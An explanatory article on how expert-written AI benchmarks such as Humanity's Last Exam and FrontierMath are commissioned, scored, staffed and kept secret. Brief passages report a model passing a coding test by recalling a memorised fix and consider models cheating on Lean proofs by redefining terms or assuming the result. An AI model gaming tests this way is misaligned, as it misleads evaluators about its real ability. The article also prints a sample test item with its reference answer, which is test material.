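# How expert-written AI test questions are commissioned, paid for and kept secret

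## What an expert-written test item is and who takes part in making one

Developers and outside researchers usually test an AI model's abilities with a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or tasks with a set procedure for running models on them and scoring the results. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens benchmarks to standardised tests and notes that new ones now "get created and solved with clockwork regularity". Test makers used to fill benchmarks largely with existing material, such as exam questions and their published answers. For the hardest tests, they now commission new questions from specialists such as mathematicians, doctors, lawyers and scientists. An item is one such question or task, together with its reference answer and the rule for grading a response.

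The two best-documented benchmarks of this kind are Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, introduced Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) first described it in *Humanity's Last Exam*. It has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects, about two fifths of them in mathematics, and a further set that the organisers do not publish. Nearly 1,000 contributors from 50 countries wrote the questions. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

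FrontierMath contains only mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, built it with more than 60 mathematicians and funding from OpenAI. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson announced it in *FrontierMath* in November 2024. Since a revision in June 2026, it has held 338 problems. Tiers 1 to 3 contain 295 of them, ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 contains 43 research-level problems.

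### The parts of one item

Epoch AI keeps nearly all of FrontierMath secret, but its *FrontierMath problems* prints a few samples in full. One of them, "Orbit counting of matrix tuples", is labelled "medium-low" in difficulty and is among the easier ones to explain.

The question is how many different sets of four matrices meet these conditions. Each matrix is a 1,000 by 1,000 table of complex numbers, and multiplying it by itself must give the identity matrix, which leaves any matrix it multiplies unchanged. In three of the six possible pairs, the order of multiplication must make no difference, and the other three pairs must satisfy a different equation. Two sets count as the same if a change of coordinates turns one into the other.

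The reference answer is 625,243,878,951. The reference answers to all the items in a benchmark form its answer key.

With the answer comes a worked solution. Its first step is to notice that the equations are exactly the ones that define the group of all rearrangements of five objects. Each permitted set of four matrices is therefore a "representation" of that group, a way of carrying out the rearrangements as transformations of a 1,000-dimensional space. Standard theory tells mathematicians that every such representation splits into basic blocks, that the blocks come in seven kinds, and that the seven kinds have dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. What remains is a counting exercise: in how many ways can blocks of these kinds add up to exactly 1,000? The number is the coefficient of t¹⁰⁰⁰ in the expansion of

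1 / ((1 − t)² (1 − t⁴)² (1 − t⁵)² (1 − t⁶)),

which a computer finds quickly. A grader does not need any of this to mark a response. A reviewer does, because the worked solution makes it possible to check the reference answer without solving the problem from nothing.

The last part of a test item is its grading rule. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model submits a short Python function called answer() that returns its result. A correct result earns one point, and a wrong or missing one earns zero. Our World in Data points out in its notes on the scores that there is no partial credit. A model can therefore lose the point through a slip in the last line of a nearly complete argument, or earn it with a bad argument that reaches the right number.

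The mathematics in this sample item is sound, but the wording is ambiguous. The three special pairs are those whose labels i and j make 3j − i a positive multiple of 5. Matrices 1 and 2 meet this condition in that order but not in reverse, and under the item's rules they must then also commute. The worked solution considers each pair only once. A solver who applied the rules to both orders, as the text literally allows, would find that all four matrices must be equal, which would reduce the answer to 1,001.

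One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Contributors had to submit the question, the answer, a detailed rationale, the subject, and their own name and institution. The organisers used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to decide whether a response matched the reference answer, so that a fraction could count as equal to the same value in decimals. Some other benchmarks set open-ended tasks, for which no single text is the right answer, so experts write a rubric, a list of criteria for marking.

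### Why test makers began to order new questions

Test makers have turned to commissioning questions, although collecting them is much cheaper, partly because older benchmarks have become saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. The standard example is MMLU, short for Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding. Its makers gathered multiple-choice questions from sources already online, including practice papers for professional exams, and language models at first did badly on them. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that leading models now score above 90%, and give this as a reason for making a harder test. At that level, a gap of a point or two between models may be due to luck or a few faulty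 questions. By November 2024, top models also scored above 90% on the older mathematics tests GSM-8K and MATH. On FrontierMath, none of the six models that Epoch AI tested that month solved more than 2% of the problems.

Hard new questions make the differences between models visible again for a while. Solaiman and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with older ones saturated more often. Humanity's Last Exam is already partway to saturation, as GPT-4o scored 2.7% on it and the later GPT-5 scored 25.3%. On its physics questions, Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, measured 47.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with the original marking and 78.7% after experts had repaired or dropped faulty items.

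The other reason is contamination, which means that a model was exposed to test items during its training or development. Its score then reflects memory as well as skill. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test it had published in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites growing contamination as one reason. The tasks come from the history of real software projects, whose later versions, including the fixes, are on the internet.

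虎嗅网's *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business-news site, describes one of the cases OpenAI found. The company's testers gave GPT-5.2 an old version of a program and asked it to fix a bug. To pass, the model had to add a parameter (a named input to a piece of code) with a specific name that the task description did not mention and that was hard to infer from the existing code. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it remembered a later version of the project adding such a parameter, then added it and passed. OpenAI also found signs of memorization in models from Anthropic and Google, and some models could give a task's identifying number.

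OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, whose makers also draw tasks from the histories of software projects. OpenAI later reported that leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Readers cannot tell from the scores alone how much of the rise comes from better programming and how much from models remembering the tasks.

A question that a specialist has just written and shown to nobody cannot be in the training data of an existing model. This is the main protection against contamination that commissioning new questions provides, and it is lost once the questions are published. The table of scores for Humanity's Last Exam has a separate listing for models released after the questions were published, because their developers could have had access to them. Secrecy is a weaker remedy for saturation. Solaiman and colleagues found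 that benchmarks curated by experts resisted saturation better, but that it made no difference whether the test data were public. The finding comes from a comparison of existing benchmarks, not an experiment, but it makes sense, since keeping an easy question secret does not make it harder.

### Who takes part

Seven roles recur in the making and use of these tests. For the two main cases they fall out as follows.

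| Role | Task | FrontierMath | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Pays for the work | OpenAI | The organisers set up a prize pool |
| Owner | Holds the rights to the items and decides who may see them | OpenAI, for the 300 problems it first commissioned | The public set is open to all; the organisers keep the rest |
| Organiser | Sets the rules, recruits people, assembles the benchmark | Epoch AI | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
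| Writer | Composes the question, answer and solution | Over 60 mathematicians | Nearly 1,000 contributors |
| Reviewer | Checks correctness, clarity and difficulty | Other expert mathematicians | People with graduate degrees in the field, then organisers and trained experts |
| Evaluator | Runs models on the items and reports scores | Epoch AI, among others | The organisers, among others |
| Tested company | Develops the models that take the test | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others |

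The same organisation can appear in several rows. OpenAI is the funder, owner and a tested company for FrontierMath, which makes it a commissioning lab, meaning an AI company that pays an outside body to produce a benchmark. Epoch AI organised the benchmark and runs models on it. The overlap was greater for SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI prepared the test, reported its own models' scores on it and later decided it was no longer worth using. Scale AI is a data vendor, meaning a company that hires experts to produce training data or tests for AI developers, so the companies whose models are tested on its exam are also potential customers.

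None of this proves that a score is wrong, and combining roles is often practical. For instance, the organiser of a secret test is the obvious party to run it. But each role gives its holder different powers. An owner may be able to read the answer key, and an evaluator chooses how much computing time and which tools a model gets.

### From specification to retirement

An item typically passes through these stages:

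1. Specification: the organiser decides on the subjects, the level and the permitted forms of answer.
2. Recruitment: the organiser finds qualified writers and agrees what they will get for their work.
3. Writing: the expert composes the question, reference answer and worked solution.
4. Difficulty test: the organiser or writer tries the question on current AI models.
5. Review: other experts check the item and send it back, accept it or reject it.
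6. Release or storage: the organiser publishes the item or keeps it secret.
7. Evaluation: an evaluator runs models on the item and grades their responses.
8. Correction: someone finds a fault, and the organiser repairs the item.
9. Retirement: the organiser withdraws the item, or evaluators stop using the whole benchmark.

Most proposed questions never make it into the final test. Humanity's Last Exam used a model filter, a rule that accepts an item only if chosen AI models fail it, before any reviewer saw the question. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts at this filter. About 13,000 questions passed it and went on to human reviewers, and 6,000 of those became candidates. The 2,500 public questions and the unpublished set came from these candidates.

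The later stages can also be repeated. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems and revised the benchmark in June 2026, correcting 135 problems and removing 12. Scores from before and after the revision therefore refer to different tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4 for the earlier version.

### Hidden from whom?

Stored test items can be kept secret in different ways, and people use the terms for these loosely. A private set consists of items that the organiser does not publish, though some outside party may still have them. A held-out set consists of items, or only their solutions, that the organiser withholds from a particular party, such as the company that paid for the benchmark.

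Only twelve of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public. The other 326 are kept from the public and from rival developers, but OpenAI has a large part of them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI has the questions and solutions it originally commissioned, except for a 50-problem held-out set. For those 50, Epoch AI gives OpenAI the questions but withholds the solutions.

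The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam describe their unpublished questions as a "private held-out set", which combines the two ideas. They withhold these questions to detect models that have overfitted to the public ones. This works only if the questions are kept off the internet and away from the developer of the model being tested.

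## Deciding what form the questions and answers must take

The rule about the form of the answer shapes the finished test more than any other rule in the organiser's specification, because it determines who or what can mark the answers and how often a guess will be right. It also excludes some kinds of expert work. For example, an organiser who wants every answer to be a number cannot ask a lawyer for advice on a contract.

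Organisers of expert-written tests mostly choose among four formats.

| Format | Marking cost | Room for guessing | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short exact or multiple-choice answer | Low: a language model compares the response with the reference answer | One in five on a five-option question; uneven on short exact answers | The reasoning, and any question on which experts differ |
| Computed mathematical object | Almost nothing: a script does it | Under 1% per item on FrontierMath | Proofs, and mathematics that does not end in a number or formula |
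| Rubric | High: often 10 to 40 separate judgements per response | No fixed rate, since a vague answer can earn some of the points | Merits and faults that the expert did not list |
| Unsolved problem with a checking program or proof checker | Low per response, though some checking programs take much labour to write | Practically none | Problems whose solutions a computer cannot check |

### Short answers and multiple choice

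Phan and colleagues wanted contributors to Humanity's Last Exam to write questions that were precise, unambiguous, solvable and "non-searchable", meaning that a quick internet search would not turn up the answer. A question had to be original or a non-trivial synthesis of published work, though writers could draw on their own unpublished research. The answer had to be short, and specialists in the field had to accept it as correct. The organisers banned open-ended questions, matters of interpretation and anything about weapons of mass destruction.

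These rules suit some subjects better than others. One sample question gives a verse of Psalm 104 in Hebrew and asks for all the syllables that end in a consonant. Because scholars may disagree about medieval pronunciation, the writer tells the solver to follow recent research and names four of the researchers. This gives the question a single answer, but a correct response shows knowledge of one group's findings rather than the ability to judge between rival accounts.

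About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options each, and the rest ask for an exact answer. The share matters because of guessing. Suppose that a quarter of a test consists of five-option questions and that nobody can guess the rest. Someone who picks options at random can expect to score

¼ × ⅕ + ¾ × 0 = 1/20 = 5%.

Guessing on every multiple-choice question in Humanity's Last Exam would earn an average score of at most 4.8% (24% of the questions × a 20% chance of guessing each one correctly), or about 120 of the 2,500 public questions. Luck would typically change that by about ten questions either way. A solver who could always rule out two of the five options before guessing would average 8%.

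GPT-4o scored 2.7%, which is below the level of random guessing, because the organisers accepted a multiple-choice question only if the models they tried did worse on it than chance. Phan and colleagues therefore warn against treating small changes in scores near zero as progress. Guessing distorts higher scores less. If GPT-5 could answer the same share of both kinds of question without guessing, and guessed at random on the remaining multiple-choice questions, its score of 25.3% would mean that it could answer about 21.5% of the questions without guessing.

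Some exact answers can still be guessed, however. The answer to the hummingbird tendon question is presumably a small whole number, so someone who knows no anatomy has a fair chance of guessing it. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged writers to alter the question, for instance by adding options. They did not set a maximum chance of guessing correctly.

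### Answers that a script can check

FrontierMath does set a maximum chance of guessing correctly. Besiroglu and colleagues call its problems "guessproof", meaning that someone who has not done the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. Reviewers check each problem for this property. The answer can be an exact whole number, a matrix, or a formula written in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and a script compares it with the known solution. If all 338 problems were at the 1% limit, a guesser would expect about three correct answers, or a score of 1%.

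The rule for the hardest tier was even stricter, according to one of its writers. Y.-H. He recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that Epoch AI flew thirty people to Berkeley in May 2025 to invent research-level problems, and that each answer had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits. The public sample by the number theorist Ken Ono has an answer of about seventy digits. The problem starts from an infinite sum, an infinite product and a chain of conditions that pick out two primes, and it ends with instructions to add two values of a polynomial, raise the sum to a power and divide.

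An answer's length is only a rough guide to how hard it is to guess. The number 2¹⁰⁰ has 31 digits, but a solver who suspects that the answer is a power of two may well try it. Guessing is harder when more answers are plausible, and the writer and reviewer have to judge how many are case by case.

The usual objection to this format is that it rewards finding the number but not proving it. In the sample item about four matrices, for example, a solver has to suspect that the equations define the group of rearrangements of five objects, and then do the count. Proving the suspicion takes more work and earns no points. In other problems, a solver might compute a few small cases, spot a pattern and extrapolate. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls guessproofing a partial defence for this reason, and cites earlier work which found that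 language models often reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning.

I think the objection is right about what the score means but does not make the score worthless. He points out that mathematicians rarely discover theorems by deduction from axioms. They guess first and justify afterwards, so a test of reaching the right answer measures something they value. The problem arises when readers take the score to mean more than that. He reports that Claude Fable had reached 90% on Tier 4 by the summer of 2026, and concludes that AI can solve "the generic research problem in any branch of mathematics" 90% of the time, provided it is well defined. But every Tier 4 problem has an exact answer that its writer already knew, and nobody grades the reasoning.

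Marking the argument takes a lot of expert work. In *First Proof* (2026), mathematicians set problems from their own research that they have solved but not published, and human experts judge the proofs. Its second round, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), had ten problems, four AI systems and 39 submitted proofs. The organisers needed thirty referees, with two or three reading each proof. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The sample is small, and a problem counted if any one of the four systems passed, but the result suggests that recent models' high scores on FrontierMath do not come mainly from lucky shortcuts.

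*First Proof* also mentions a side effect of numerical answers. If a script can mark a response, a developer can use the same script to reward a model during training, which makes it easier to train for the test.

### Rubrics for professional work

Experts write a rubric for work such as a doctor's advice or a lawyer's memo, because neither a script nor a reference answer is enough to mark it. The best-known example is HealthBench (Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tests how language models reply in conversations about health. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that 262 physicians took part and that the test has 48,562 hand-written criteria.

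In an invented example, a woman writes that one side of her father's face has drooped and that he has been slurring his words for an hour, and asks whether to let him sleep. A physician writes four criteria for the reply and assigns points to each, using negative points for things a good reply should not contain. A model then replies, and a grader decides whether each criterion applies.

| Criterion | Points | Does it apply? |
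|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance at once | +10 | Yes |
| Explains that these are signs of a stroke | +5 | Yes |
| Tells her to note when the symptoms began | +5 | No |
| Suggests giving him aspirin | −8 | Yes |

The aspirin criterion is negative because some strokes are caused by bleeding, which aspirin can make worse. The score is the sum of the points that apply, divided by the sum of all the positive points:

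(10 + 5 − 8) / (10 + 5 + 5) = 7/20 = 0.35.

A reply can score below zero on a single item. The evaluator averages over all the items and counts a negative average as zero.

Benchmark designers also choose the scoring formula. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, uses only positive weights and divides the weight of the criteria met by the total weight. The physician would therefore have to reverse the last criterion to "does not suggest aspirin", worth 8. The same reply would then score 15/28, or 0.54. Scores from two rubric benchmarks may therefore not be comparable, even when the experts cared about the same things.

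Another language model usually does the marking, because there are so many judgements to make. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) applied HealthBench's method to law and finance. For it, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks with 19,356 criteria, between 10 and 30 for each task. Marking 20 models three times each on the whole set takes more than 1.1 million yes-or-no decisions. To make those decisions easy, the writers were told that each criterion had to cover only one point, contain everything needed to judge it, and be something most readers would agree on. Writers chose one of six levels for each criterion, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", before settling on a number.

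To choose a marker, Akyürek and colleagues had several language models and two experts judge the same replies to 101 tasks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two markers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 0.60 with the experts, and the experts reached 0.59 with each other. The model was about as good a marker as a second expert, but even the two experts were far from full agreement. An independent expert endorsed 93.9% of the marking criteria as valid. That percentage is not on the same scale as kappa, but professionals seem to find it easier to agree on what a good answer contains than on whether a particular reply contains it.

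Guessing has no fixed success rate here. The PRBench results give only weak support to the worry that long, hedging replies do well because each extra point could match a criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote some of the longest replies, but in finance it scored about the same as Kimi K2 Thinking, whose replies were much shorter. Negative criteria help only with mistakes the expert foresaw, and a sound idea the expert did not foresee gets no points.

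Rubrics are also expensive to write. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, paid each expert $44.10 to $73.50 per item for a reference answer and a rubric, and assigned three experts to every item. For *Xpertbench* (2026), language models drafted the rubrics and experts refined and weighted them. Most tasks ended up with 15 to 40 checkpoints. The survey cites a medical study in which AI-written rubrics, after repeated refinement, ranked models about as consistently as physicians do, at a thousandth of the cost. I would want to know more about what such rubrics leave out, though, because a model that tends to omit a danger from its advice may also omit it from the criteria it drafts.

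### Problems that nobody has solved

Short answers, computed objects and rubrics all depend on an expert who knows in advance what a good response looks like. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the classic reasoning test as a set of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in several hours. Models have become too good for such tests, and one suggested alternative is to set tasks that no human can yet do.

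Epoch AI has built two benchmarks of unsolved problems. The problems can be public because there is no answer key to leak and no solution for a model to have memorised. However, it is difficult to mark a solution that nobody has seen before.

FrontierMath: Open Problems uses problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One item was to find a polynomial of degree 23 with whole-number coefficients whose roots have a particular symmetry, the Mathieu group M₂₃. A computer can quickly test any polynomial that a model proposes, but searching blindly for one is hopeless. Other items require a construction that works for every whole number, which no program can test in full. In those cases, Epoch AI asks for an algorithm and runs it on numbers for which no construction is known.

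Mathematicians put considerable work into writing or helping to design a separate checking program for each item. Some of the programs check only for strong numerical evidence, so an accepted answer is not always proven correct. In July 2026 Epoch AI withdrew two problems whose programs could not reliably identify a correct solution. A failed attempt is also hard to interpret, because a program can confirm that an object has the required property but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form. The format also favours combinatorics and number theory, where concrete objects are common. Whole areas of mathematics in which the goal is a general theorem hardly appear.

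FrontierMath Erdős avoids several of these limits by requiring formal proofs. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems there that were still open in August 2026. Each is stated in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The model must prove either the conjecture or its negation, so the test can include conjectures that turn out to be false. A correct verdict without a proof scores zero, whereas random guessing on a true-or-false test of the same 68 statements would score about 50%.

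The other concern was that a model might cheat, for example by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or by adding the result as an assumption. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore use a separate checker, which compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof in a sealed environment. People still have to check that the Lean statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that AI had translated, and the other 50 came from a public library maintained by Google DeepMind.

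Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. In the first run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), at a cost of $218 and $247. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. The score depends partly on the budget. GPT-6 Astra also disproved a conjecture that Erdős posed in 1931, but the result did not count because it cost $405. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, which cost over $220,000 in all, it solved five of the 68 at least once.

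The low scores may also understate the models' mathematical ability, because a correct idea doesn't count until the model has written it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case from outside the benchmark, where an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines of Lean. The Lean version was so long mainly because it needed a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain. Epoch AI had avoided Lean for Open Problems partly because of this burden.

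Openness has another drawback for both benchmarks, because later models can learn any solution that someone publishes. Open Problems loses an item whenever a person or a machine solves it, so Epoch AI reports which problems have been solved and gives no percentage score. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, the first problem solved by AI was a conjecture that the mathematician Will Brian had published with a colleague in 2019 and had tried several times to prove. By He's count, ten of the 49 problems had been solved by autumn 2026, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI. The M₂₃ polynomial is among them. Six of the ten come from the lowest of four grades of importance, "moderately interesting", and one from the highest, "breakthrough".

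Problems in the Erdős set have been solved faster. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, less than two months after the launch. Many of those solutions came on 6 October, when OpenAI published a large batch of results from an internal model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The solved problems can stay in the test for existing models, because none that Epoch AI had evaluated by then had a published training cutoff later than June. For models trained on later data, Epoch AI can drop the solved problems and compare all models on the rest. That would leave at most 51 problems, each worth about two percentage points. These are presumably harder, so a later model could be better at mathematics than GPT-6 Astra and still score lower on them than Astra did on the full set.

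## Finding and vetting the experts

Once the format is settled, some organisers put out an open call for question writers, and some invite and interview candidates. Others go back to writers from an earlier benchmark, recruit students through a course, or hire working professionals. The main difference is whether the organiser lets in almost anybody and then tests their questions, as in an open call, or tests people before they write any, as in hiring.

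### The open call

Humanity's Last Exam recruited its question writers through a public call. The Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* asked specialists in all fields for questions and offered prizes and co-authorship of the resulting paper. The call appeared about a week after OpenAI released a new model (evidently o1, in September 2024) and closed on 1 November, so writers had six or seven weeks. After the benchmark came out, the organisers reopened the platform, and thousands of late submissions gave them a second private set.

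The call required no credential, but it "strongly encouraged" writers to have five years in a technical industry job or to be PhD students or above, because undergraduates' questions had tended to be too easy for the models. As a rule of thumb, a question was probably too easy if a randomly chosen undergraduate could understand it.

The contributors came from more than 500 institutions. Phan and colleagues list affiliations that include Stanford, Cambridge and CERN, but also a high school, a honey and beekeeping consultancy and a dance-teaching business. Well over a hundred contributors are listed as independent researchers. Others worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models the exam tests.

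It helps to know who wrote a question, because the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full. A beekeeper can still write a good question about bees. Every question also had to be one that the models failed and that reviewers with graduate degrees approved. The organisers eventually used one kind of track record. When they audited a sample of questions before release, they treated an author's low acceptance rate as a warning sign about that author's other questions.

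An open call misses people who do not follow AI news and people who cannot spend days on a question that may earn them nothing. It also favours people comfortable writing technical English, which the rules required. The call banned questions on virology, so virologists could not submit questions in their own field.

### Invitation and interview

Epoch AI began by sending mathematicians unsolicited offers of money for a problem for Tier 4, the research-level part of FrontierMath. Asok (2025), in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update*, reports that many dismissed the offer because they did not know the sender or had no interest in the money. People were already discussing these requests at a large mathematics meeting in Seattle in January 2025. To speed things up, Epoch AI then organised the Berkeley meeting, a symposium on 17 and 18 May, at least four months after the first requests.

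Epoch AI advertised the symposium on social media and e-mailed individual mathematicians. Asok says that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, interviewed some of those who were interested, and that some had to produce a trial problem. Epoch AI expected everyone it accepted to arrive with a problem that tested mastery of a technique from their own research.

A trial problem is probably a better check than a CV, because it shows whether a mathematician can turn research knowledge into a question with one checkable answer. Good mathematicians don't automatically know how to do this. Few participants knew beforehand which problems a model could easily solve, and the group spent most of the first day testing drafts on models to find out. One geometer found it quite difficult to write any interesting problem within the rules.

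The group was narrow in other ways. Most participants came from California, many already knew one another, and all had some interest in AI. Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* lists five judges, one each for topology, analysis, number theory, combinatorics and algebraic geometry, and four worked at Californian universities. Asok calls the participants "a rather thin cross-section of mathematicians" and contrasts the event with a workshop held by Google DeepMind and the Institute for Advanced Study, which tried to select participants more randomly. The symposium was likely to miss mathematicians with no interest in AI and those who worry about lending legitimacy to AI companies' projects.

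Where an author lives hardly affects the soundness of any single problem. But the mix of contributors matters when readers take the score as a measure of research mathematics in general, because the problems reflect the fields and favourite techniques of the people who took part.

### Writers who have done it before

Hiring people who have written test questions before avoids much of the training. *COMPOSITE-STEM* (Waters, Nuzzi and Looram, 2026) describes 70 science and mathematics tasks that PortexAI, the authors' company, collected mainly from people who had already written for Humanity's Last Exam and similar benchmarks. The paper names 20 contributors, and 16 of those names also appear in the contributor lists of Humanity's Last Exam.

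Here writers qualify largely through their earlier accepted questions, along with publications and research posts. With only 20 writers, the company can also give each one more attention than would be possible with a thousand. Its staff held detailed calls with the writers, ran their drafts on current models and reported what had gone wrong, so that the writers could fix the wording or the rubric. This seems particularly useful for rubric tasks, which made up about half of the set and which the rules of Humanity's Last Exam had excluded.

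The drawback is that the same people keep writing the questions. Specialists who ignored the first call are unlikely to hear about the second. The writers who got through in 2024 had also shown a particular talent for finding things that that year's models got wrong. Two benchmarks with mostly the same authors may reflect the same tastes and blind spots. Doing well on both would then be weaker evidence of a model's general ability than doing well on tests written by two unconnected groups.

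### Students on a course

QuestBench goes against the advice about undergraduates. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) describes how researchers at Peking University recruited students through course instructors and taught them to write questions for AI systems that search the web. The benchmark has 256 questions in Chinese, written by 85 students. The students' credential was advanced coursework in their own fields. They reported those fields themselves, using 37 different labels that the researchers merged into 14.

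In a course, the organiser has time to teach people how to write test questions, and classmates can look for flaws in each other's drafts. Each question went through three rounds of review, which checked that the answer was correct, that the marking rules were clear, and that no shortcut would let a system skip the intended reasoning.

All four of the researchers' main baseline systems failed on 128 of the questions, half of the total. This does not contradict what the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam found, because these questions are difficult in a different way. One asks for the document number of an official American record of a meeting in October 1962 between a television reporter and a Soviet intelligence officer. The systems often found the right volume but picked a neighbouring document. A good student of international relations knows how such archives work and can write this kind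 of question without being able to write a research-level mathematics problem. The researchers had also used a search-enabled model to remove questions that were too easy.

QuestBench contains nothing from the natural sciences, engineering or medicine. Students also lack professional experience. A law student may know which version of a statute applies, but is less likely to know what to tell a client about it.

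### Practising professionals

For tests of professional work, organisers hire people who do the work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the occupations for *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks, before recruiting anyone. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the largest total pay, provided that at least 60% of the tasks were digital. This gave them 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors.

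Writers needed at least four years of experience in the occupation and a résumé that showed recognition, promotion and management responsibility. They then had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. On average they had 14 years of experience.

This is the most thorough vetting of writers among the routes described here. OpenAI has a reason for it, because the professionals' own work is the standard for judging the models. Graders compare a model's spreadsheet or report with one that a human professional produced for the same task, and say which is better, so a mediocre writer would make the models look good. In Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, a poorly qualified writer who happened to have the right answer would do no harm.

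Requiring promotions and management experience excludes junior staff, who do much of the routine work in many offices, and skilled people who never wanted to manage anyone. The rule about digital tasks excludes most manual trades.

An organiser can also hand the search to a data vendor. Patwardhan and colleagues thank "vendor partners" without naming them or saying what they did. A vendor may already have a list of specialists, which should make hiring quicker. But the organiser then depends on the vendor's checks, and some of the same specialists may also be writing training data for AI companies. Vendors also publish their own tests. Waters and colleagues cite two by Mercor, one of professional tasks in law, finance, consulting and medicine, and one of 480 tasks in simulated workplaces.

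### How the pool shapes the test

The 2,500 public questions in Humanity's Last Exam are spread very unevenly across subjects. The percentages below come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, and the numbers of questions are calculated from them.

| Subject | Share | Questions (about) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% | 1,025 |
| Biology and medicine | 11% | 275 |
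| Computer science and AI | 10% | 250 |
| Physics | 9% | 225 |
| Humanities and social science | 9% | 225 |
| Other | 9% | 225 |
| Chemistry | 7% | 175 |
| Engineering | 4% | 100 |

The exam has about ten mathematics questions for every engineering question, and more than four for every question in the humanities and social sciences combined. The organisers acknowledge that it leans towards science and mathematics. This was partly deliberate, since they also say that the exam emphasises mathematics problems that test deep reasoning.

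The rest follows from how an open call works. If the organiser sets no quotas, the number of questions in a subject is

writers who respond × questions per writer × share of questions accepted.

Small differences between fields in the number of writers, questions per writer and acceptance rate multiply. Suppose 200 mathematicians and 100 engineers respond, and each sends ten questions. If the organiser accepts 20% of the mathematics questions and 10% of the engineering questions, the test ends up with 400 in mathematics and 100 in engineering, or four times as many questions from twice as many writers. The acceptance rates could easily differ like this because mathematics questions often have short, undisputed answers, while an engineer's best questions often involve a judgement about cost or safety.

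A few keen contributors can make a subject prominent. Phan and colleagues list classical ballet among the exam's most popular subjects, alongside law and neuroscience. The affiliations include a dance-teaching business, which may well be part of the reason. Contributors chose the subject label for each question themselves, so the boundaries between neighbouring subjects are rough.

The make-up of the pool does not fully determine a test's mix of subjects. COMPOSITE-STEM drew on many of the same writers, yet only seven of its 70 tasks are in mathematics. GDPval keeps the pool from affecting the mix by fixing the numbers in advance, with 30 tasks for each of its 44 occupations. That choice gives an occupation with millions of workers the same weight as a small one.

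These shares affect the headline score, which is an average over all the questions. Take an invented model that answers 50% of the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam and 20% of the questions in every other subject. Its overall score is

0.41 × 50% + 0.59 × 20% = 32.3%.

If the eight subject groups counted equally, the same model would score 23.75%. An AI company that improved only its model's mathematics would raise the overall score a lot, and a reader might mistake that for progress across all academic subjects.

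### What writers sign and what they should know first

Writers usually have to agree to terms about originality, ownership and confidentiality before an organiser accepts their questions. Organisers tend to publish the originality terms in some detail and say much less about ownership.

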